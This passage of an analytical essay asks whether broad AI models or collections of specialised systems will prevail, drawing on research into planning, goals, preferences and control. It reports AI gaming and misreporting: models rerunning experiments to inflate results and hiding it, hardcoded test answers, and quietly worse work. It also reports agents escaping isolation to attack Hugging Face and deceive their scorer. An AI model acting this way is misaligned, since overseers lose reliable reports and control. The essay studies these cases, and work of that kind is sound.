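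Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyming word changed too, which suggests that the model had been writing towards a particular ending. The researchers could also insert an unrelated word, such as "green", and make the line end with it. But the evidence consisted of a few examples from one model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because the model's weights are private.

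Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's internal activity at a single point near the end of the first line to push it from one rhyme to another. One model had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

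Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters. Some of the effect may have a simpler cause, because a line about birds could lead to "sing" without any plan to rhyme.

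*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and the words leading up to it. A simple test is to have the model complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

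The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed, and suppressing its representation of the coming word made it worse at this. Smaller models sometimes computed the right answer but did not use it in time, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The same models did less well with couplets. They selected a rhyme sound in advance but did little to fit the earlier words to it. Changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line often changed the couplet's final word, and the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to that final word were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words.

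Ma and Rui found a similar gap between having information and using it. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that rhymed differently, the output changed substantially only in Gemma-3-27B, which wrote the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find what looks like a plan in a model that doesn't use it.

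The 2026 studies reached different results partly because they tested different things. Maar and colleagues chose the point in the text where a change had the largest effect, which could be the rhyming word itself. A model would respond to a change there even if it only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme. The stricter tests are better evidence on planning, and they suggest that small and medium-sized language models look ahead only inconsistently. Even the original "rabbit" result shows only that a model aimed at a chosen word, not that it compared the predicted results of several possible lines.

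These models are all much smaller or older than the best current systems, which may not share their limits. Current agents also write out plans in ordinary language before they act, and they can do this whether or not they plan silently.

Hanna and Ameisen think language models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the tasks where planning reduces training errors most. That would explain why a model can anticipate "accountant" when it chooses "an" but can't plan a rhyme. If so, a very broad model could have many small planning skills without a general planner.

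They suggest that next-word training may weaken the pressure to plan. During training, the model always continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still gets "an" as input for the next prediction, which makes "accountant" easy to guess. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, as the Sokoban network did when it pushed a box into a corner.

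## Have collections of specialised systems kept up with general models?

In 2019, Drexler expected diminishing returns from stretching one system over the whole range of human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what generalising on that scale could mean. The AI of the time supported this view, with separate networks for recognising faces, dividing scenes into objects, translating sentences and playing Go. Drexler expected the separation to last because people learn unrelated subjects, such as organic chemistry and financial management, separately and in parallel, and he thought machine learning would benefit from the same arrangement.

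Language models have proved him wrong about how much one system can learn. Chemistry, accounting and law are all recorded as text, so a model can learn all three through one training task, predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one general model now leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the games whose rules and aims the player has to discover.

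General models are still less reliable at ordinary jobs than these scores suggest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them the regular work of a research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met about 65% of the marking criteria. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task that one of the institute's researchers tried to give it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of only 12% on very hard problems from eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading. Specialised systems could do much better than this, but the results don't show that a collection of them would.

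### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialised systems will keep outperforming general ones. For example, they say the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

Their mathematical argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which say that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a problem has ten yes-or-no inputs, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and a learner has seen the right answers to 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to fill in the other 24 answers. If all of these are equally likely, any method will get 12 of the 24 right on average, the same as tossing a coin. A method can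 do better only by assuming something about the problem, and it will do worse on problems where that assumption is false.

The theorem is correct, but it gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow about 10³⁰⁸ different rules, of which at most about 10³⁰ have a description shorter than 100 bits. Most tasks that people care about have some such pattern, since otherwise nobody could learn them from experience. A learner that favours simple patterns can therefore beat chance on a wide range of useful tasks, while doing worse on random ones that nobody needs. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything computable, but it gives no reason to prefer fifty narrow systems to one broad system for fifty useful tasks.

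Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar objection when LeCun argued in 2025 that human intelligence isn't general. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but a specialist couldn't learn problems that have no pattern either. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that newer general methods succeed by exploiting structure shared by a family of tasks, which is most of what a defender of general models needs to show.

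A simpler version of their argument is about resources. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. For a finite number of tasks, the outcome depends on how much they share. Suppose each of *N* tasks requires *K* units of knowledge, and a fraction *q* of that knowledge is common to all of them. Separate systems have to store *NK* units in total, while a single system needs

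*qK* + *N*(1 − *q*)*K*

If 50 tasks each need 100 units and 60% of those units are common to all the tasks, the separate systems need 5,000 units in total and the single system needs 2,060. If only 5% are common, the single system still needs 4,755, so combining the systems reduces the total only slightly. The first case is more realistic for office work, because most of it uses knowledge of language, arithmetic and everyday life. Work on proteins and doing laundry have little in common, so they are closer to the second case.

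Combining tasks can also do harm, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. Training changes a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors, and two tasks may need opposite changes. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the directions that increase the errors on each task fastest. A small training step of size η against both at once changes the error on the first task by about

−η(|*g*₁|² + *g*₁ · *g*₂)

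If *g*₁ is (1, 0) and *g*₂ is (−2, 1), the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1, so the error on the first task rises by η, while the error on the second falls by 3η. Training would include this step because it reduces the total error, even though it makes the system worse at the first task.

A larger network can reduce such conflicts by using different parameters for different tasks. Google's translator for 12 language pairs was no bigger than a model for one pair, and it did slightly worse than the best single-pair models. Drexler notes that later, far larger multilingual models improved on earlier single models. Interference is a problem for a network of a given size, but it does not set a fixed limit on how many tasks one network can learn.

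The biological argument is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that organisms face persistent trade-offs between ways of life, but the reviews they cite, by Futuyma and Moreno and by Forister and colleagues, give that claim only mixed support.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning in arbitrary environments can take an impossible amount of computation, which a specialised system avoids by handling only certain environments and goals. A general system can use the same shortcuts once it recognises the kind of problem it has, but it may not always do so.

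They also doubt that current language models can manage long tasks, because small errors accumulate over many steps, much as gaps do in a collection of services. This argument depends on mistakes going uncorrected, but a coding agent can run its program, see that it crashes and fix it.

They recommend "superhuman adaptable intelligence" rather than a set of fixed tools. It would be able to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect it to consist of several kinds of model, and they want it to include world models so that it can plan. Specialisation in their sense is therefore compatible with a good deal of open-ended judgment and planning.

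### Proteins and hurricanes

Protein science is a good test because it produced the best example of a successful specialised system, AlphaFold. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models doing the reverse, designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For instance, to make a small protein that would attach to a target called IL-7Rα, a model first suggested how the two molecules might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and building blocks.

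The table compares the general models with specialised ones. The laboratory figures and the fragment test come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and the other figures from the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
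| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Work out how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Make small proteins that bind a target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2 with specialised models) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |

The general models did better in the three computer tests, although GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. Memorisation is less likely to help in the laboratory test, where 35 of 322 designs (11%) bound their targets. That is well below RFdiffusion's 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments. Eighteen of the 35 successes were against one target and only one was against another, so the choice of targets could explain much of the gap.

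The 10.9% result also depended on specialised models. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. The general models were also weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is what DeepMind built AlphaFold to do. So far, the protein results support Goldfeder and colleagues on structure prediction but not on protein design, where one broad system has caught up with several specialists in computer tests.

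Specialised AI has done very well at forecasting hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that WeatherNext predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. By early September, its track forecasts for the 2026 season had also been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both oceans.

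*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there in early October as a Category 2 hurricane. Being specialised wasn't enough by itself, though, as other AI weather models differ considerably from DeepMind's (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

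None of these comparisons includes a general AI model, so they show that a narrow system can beat human experts and conventional software, but not that it would beat a general model. DeepMind's decision to build a separate system for weather is stronger evidence, because the company also makes Gemini, one of the leading general models. Forecasting suits a specialist because there are decades of records to learn from and a clear measure of error, the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. The Hurricane Center's staff have used the model since 2025 as one of several sources, and they judge how far to trust it in each case.

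### Designs that mix the two

Many of the largest "general" networks are divided internally, like the 2017 translation system with its thousands of experts. In these mixture-of-experts networks, a component called a router scores each expert for the current piece of text, and only those with the highest scores run. If *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight, the combined output is

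*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the network uses the best two. A standard formula turns those two scores into weights of e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73 and e/(e² + e) ≈ 0.27, and the other two experts are not used. This lets a network store many more parameters than it uses at any moment. According to Drexler, the translation system had 137 billion parameters, and the design increased its capacity more than a thousandfold with little loss of efficiency.

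Goldfeder and colleagues see mixture-of-experts networks as evidence that uniform, all-purpose processing doesn't work well, and they are right about that. But the experts are trained together, and one of them would usually be useless on its own. Drexler himself expected the best divisions between components to have soft boundaries, because a component that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from one trained on mathematics. He thought developers would choose the divisions for efficiency, not to limit what any part could do. Mixture-of-experts networks therefore support specialisation inside a system, but they provide little evidence that broad competence can be built from separate, bounded services.

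A router can also choose between whole models. If a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one 10 cents, sending 80% of requests to the small one reduces the average cost to 2.8 cents. But both models may be general, so routing can save money without using narrow models. Routing also fails when a hard request looks easy, a weakness it shares with matching tasks to services by similarity.

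*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that split a task among copies of themselves and then combine the results. It also reports that single models do something similar when developers reward them only for correct answers. Their written reasoning increasingly resembles a debate between several points of view, and strengthening this pattern improves accuracy. Evans and colleagues conclude that advanced intelligence will be a society and not a single mind. The evidence favours dividing up the work, but since every copy keeps the full abilities of the original, it supports Drexler's later model, with narrow roles for broad systems, more than his original tiles.

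A general model that calls narrow tools, as in OpenAI's laboratory test, is the arrangement that best preserves separate services. Drexler anticipated part of this in 2019, when he predicted that neural networks would use ordinary programs for tasks such as physical simulation and symbolic mathematics. Each tool can stay bounded, and engineers can test it by itself. The general model chooses the tool, prepares its input and decides whether the result makes sense. It is therefore the coordinator in Drexler's scheme, and it provides most of the system's breadth. The tools add accuracy where there is plenty of data and a clear way to score the results.

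### Can AI build the missing services?

A collection of services can cover new kinds of work only if something builds the services it lacks. AI can already do part of this. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a rather vague instruction. Better models also help people do such work faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

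These examples mostly involve applying or improving known methods, but some gaps may require a new one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models do research on their own without internet access. None came up with a fundamentally new method, and the most successful changes resembled ones already in the literature. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

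*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI training, and no internet access.

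On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for the technique making training much slower and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average even when nothing has improved. Both models recognised this in their working notes. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up,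 and Sol left its reruns out.

Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training and seemed to remember its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without citing a source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as coming up with one.

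This is one test built around one invention, and most gaps would take less to fill. A company that wants to translate another language or detect a new kind of fraud can probably use an existing training method. The test matters more for unfamiliar work, where existing methods may not be good enough. The builders in all these experiments were also general models. Drexler expected AI development to be divided into many narrower jobs, such as choosing a network design or an algorithm, coordinated by a higher-level service. In these tests, one broad agent did the whole job, from the first idea to the write-up.

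The inflated results may be a bigger problem for a collection of services than the low scores. If a builder openly fails, the system can pass the task to a person, but if the builder reports success for a service that doesn't work, the system will start sending tasks to that service. Owen and Bye found that people had to check every result, so people were still making the judgments that the builder was supposed to automate.

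## Does breadth bring goals of its own?

Nate Soares argues that AI systems will come to behave as if they want things, but his argument depends on how long their tasks are, not on how many kinds they can do.

Soares uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it threw out the oranges someone had put in, fetched apples from a cupboard and found a socket, people would have reason to say it had a goal, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches it against many different replies.

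Long real-world tasks involve many setbacks. A team designing a new engine may lose a supplier, find a crack in a test part and learn that the safety rules have changed. A system that drifted toward a different target after each setback would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares thinks this is almost true by definition.

He adds that the target needn't be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and friends, and later invented contraception. An AI might similarly acquire a mixture of aims that happened to go with high scores in training. If it is very good at getting around obstacles, it would treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

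Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares give a newer version of this argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't just decide to produce a docile tool, because training rewards whatever works, including cheating that nobody catches. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Users reported that it occasionally hid this. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that longer tasks require more initiative.

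The claim about setbacks is hard to dispute, but it only establishes that a system will persist at a task. A mountain guide can spend all day getting a climber down through a storm and drop that goal once the climber is safe. Claude's cheating supports the further claim that a system may pursue something other than what its user intended. But Claude's aim was to pass the test it had been given, and nothing suggests that this aim carried over to unrelated work.

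The argument also leaves open which part of a system holds the target. Medieval builders kept to the plan of a cathedral for a century, although no mason lived to see both the start and the finish. In Drexler's open agency, people and written plans could similarly hold the target while each AI system worked on a short assignment. The organisation as a whole would want the result in Soares's sense without any single AI system having to want it.

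### Long tasks and broad ones

Breadth and horizon can vary separately:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks with setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | Reading X-rays | Running a power grid for a year |
| Many kinds of task | Answering exam questions in any subject | Carrying out research in any field |

Soares's argument applies to the right-hand column. It gives no reason to expect that a system that answers exam questions will want things, however many subjects it covers. Richens and colleagues' theorems about world models also depend more on the length of an agent's goals than on their number.

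Breadth and long-horizon work are still connected. A year-long project involves many kinds of problems, so a system that can complete such a project without help needs considerable breadth. A broad system doesn't need to be able to work over long periods, unless breadth means being able to do everything people do. That includes projects lasting months or years, so Soares's argument would apply to a system that broad.

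### How much agency do the counterexamples have?

Base models are very broad and show little sign of a stable goal. A base model will continue a sermon or a ransom note, depending on which opening it is given. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". That is, the models have a state that changes from step to step, but they pursue an objective only if training makes them do so. Hägele and colleagues offer this as background and don't test it.

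The training method supports their description. A base model's predictions never change the text it trains on, so it gets no practice at making the world easier to predict.

But a base model can imitate an agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that learning to predict human writing may mean learning to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. If someone connected a base model to a computer and gave it the opening of a story about a determined thief, the continuation might include commands that work. The thief's goal would last only as long as the story, but the commands could do harm in that time.

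OpenAI's recent mathematics is a better test of Soares's argument because the work is much harder. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026).

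A model may do a great deal of work in response to a single prompt. Proving a hard theorem usually involves trying several approaches, discovering that a promising step is false and starting again. A model that does this in one run is planning and persisting, and in Soares's sense it wants the proof. The manuscripts are therefore weak evidence against his claim about persistence. They are better evidence that a model can do difficult work without goals of its own, since people chose the problems and each successful run ended in a document.

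Mathematics also makes it easy for a system to stay within bounds. Nobody withdraws its permission to act halfway through a proof, and money or influence would do little to make an incorrect proof correct. The reported progress covers only about 9% of the problems, and the manuscripts don't show how the model behaved on the rest.

### An AI trained only to predict

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep the breadth of a language model without its imitation of human drives. He and his colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, centred on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

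Ordinary training text mixes facts with things people say. The design would first relabel this text, so that "the bridge is safe" in a press release becomes a record that a certain company said so on a certain date. Only things like measurements, proofs and computed results would count as direct facts. The Predictor would then treat the bridge's safety as one hidden fact that might explain the company's statement, and fear of a lawsuit as another. Goals that people express in the text would become evidence about those people, and the Predictor would not be trained to write as though it shared those goals.

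The Predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting with some initial beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.

Accuracy alone wouldn't stop the Predictor from steering events, because some predictions come true when people hear them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every announcement in that range is correct. The Predictor could hold the number near 5 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

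To prevent this, they require training to be consequence-invariant. Training may not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on results in the world, and also choosing between saved versions according to how well things went after release. In the example, nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, so the ideal Predictor's announcements *Q* for a number *z* should be mirror images:

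*Q*(up | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(up | −*z*)

A Predictor that steered toward 5 would break the rule by announcing 75% at both 3 and −3, but one that steered toward 0 would comply with it by announcing 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule allows some steering. They also expect a partly trained Predictor to break the rule through ordinary mistakes, so they apply it to the training process and not to every version of the Predictor that training produces.

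Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main theorem limits the probability:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

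Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had a 1% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because one mistaken belief about psychology could cause thousands of similar errors.

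The Predictor takes no actions. Any agency is in the scaffold, the code around the Predictor, which people can read and audit. The scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor predicts that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm by too much.

For a long research project, the scaffold might ask the Predictor which experiment would probably be most informative, then order that experiment. The Predictor would supply much of the judgment, but the goal would be in the code, where people could inspect it. The whole system would still want the result in Soares's sense, so the design doesn't show that long projects can do without agency. It is much less clear how well simple code could decide what to ask after an unexpected setback, and Drexler's coordinator faces the same problem.

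Nobody has shown that Scientist AI works at scale. The 2026 paper is a mathematical argument that sets requirements for relabelling the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Its accuracy results assume enough data and computation, and there is no practical way to calculate *C* or *R* directly. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to later work. It is therefore unknown whether such a system could match one trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks.

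### Do larger models have steadier preferences?

A system with goals of its own should prefer some outcomes to others whatever task it has. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a score to every outcome. If outcome *x* has an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², the model should choose it over *y* with probability

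P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the higher-scoring outcome 76% of the time.

The scores fit larger models better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. In free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

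Some of the preferences were not what developers wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that they resist being changed.

These results link breadth to something like goals, because Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with a test of general knowledge. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides breadth, including how developers train them after pretraining.

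Later work disputes how coherent the preferences are. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking, with the same kind of random noise on every outcome, it would prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 65% would break this rule without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and data set it tested.

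That shows that a low rate of cycles is a weak test of whether a model has one settled ranking. It doesn't completely refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula lets some outcomes have noisier scores than others and can therefore break the rule too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) makes the related objection that Mazeika and colleagues treat the leftover inconsistency as random variation, although a model's preferences also change with the setting in which people use it.

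In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first ranked seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

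Other AI models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models that wrote the entries to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they were capable of better work. A preference that appears when someone asks about it, but doesn't affect how hard the model works, is more like an opinion than a goal.

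One result points the other way. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written when no cause was mentioned. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals, so some models seem to have quietly done worse work. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the aversion may come from the developers, but it still carried over into tasks where the user had asked for good work.

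### Are failures in long tasks random?

Soares's argument predicts that systems which do well on long tasks will be consistent about what they pursue. Hägele and colleagues studied consistency by giving models the same questions at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always made the same mistake would score 0, and one whose mistakes were entirely inconsistent would score 1.

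The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones.

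A model's incoherence can rise even as its bias and variance both fall. Suppose one model has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its error (bias squared plus variance) is 5 and its incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0.2. A better model with a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75 has an error of 1 and an incoherence of 0.75. The better model is less erratic, but a larger share of its error is random.

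Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments don't fully support this conclusion because they measured whether results were consistent, and results can vary even when the goal stays the same. A chess player who always wants to win can still lose in many different ways. The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues say that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

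### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their messages and written reasoning.

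METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. METR lists seven:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the task, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
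| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task told the agent to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives an agent.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling people what was happening, and none in which it tried to. Agents seldom seemed interested in deceiving people and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

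This behaviour fits much of Soares's argument. When the intended route failed, the agents kept returning to one target, a passing score, which isn't quite what OpenAI had asked for. The behaviour fits less well with the idea that failures are random, since hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues' warning about rewarding the wrong thing may explain why they did.

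It is less clear that the agents had goals of their own. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, emphasises their altruism, saying that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to complete its task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator.

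The commenter's explanation covers most of the motives in the table, but not the sacrifices. Some agents sacrificed less than it appears, because their task was impossible and they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others helped even though they expected no benefit, and some passed on their findings as their runs were ending. Helping the group counts as an aim beyond what OpenAI had asked for. Some of the persistence belonged to the group, as in a honeybee swarm, because its projects continued after individual agents had stopped. But METR studied only one week of work on one kind of task, so its evidence can't show whether the agents would have pursued the same aims elsewhere.

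The incident is also weak evidence about breadth. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Sol is a very broad model, so persistence may have mattered more than breadth. The evidence would be much stronger if the share of agents running on each model were known.

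A wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and not the probability of a disaster. The evidence leaned slightly against the models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

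No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The Hugging Face attack happened later, and it is more realistic evidence because nobody designed the test to tempt agents into attacking another company. But the test was of hacking, so looking for ways into other people's systems was close to the assigned work. An agent doing a company's accounts might respond differently to an impossible task.

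## Why do builders turn broad tools into agents?

Companies may turn a broad tool into an agent even when its tasks don't require one, because an agent doesn't have to wait for a person. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this makes agents worth more, and that acting also makes a system more intelligent because it can choose its own data, experiments and computation. If both claims are right, anyone who sticks with tools will fall behind competitors who switch to agents.

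### Waiting for approval

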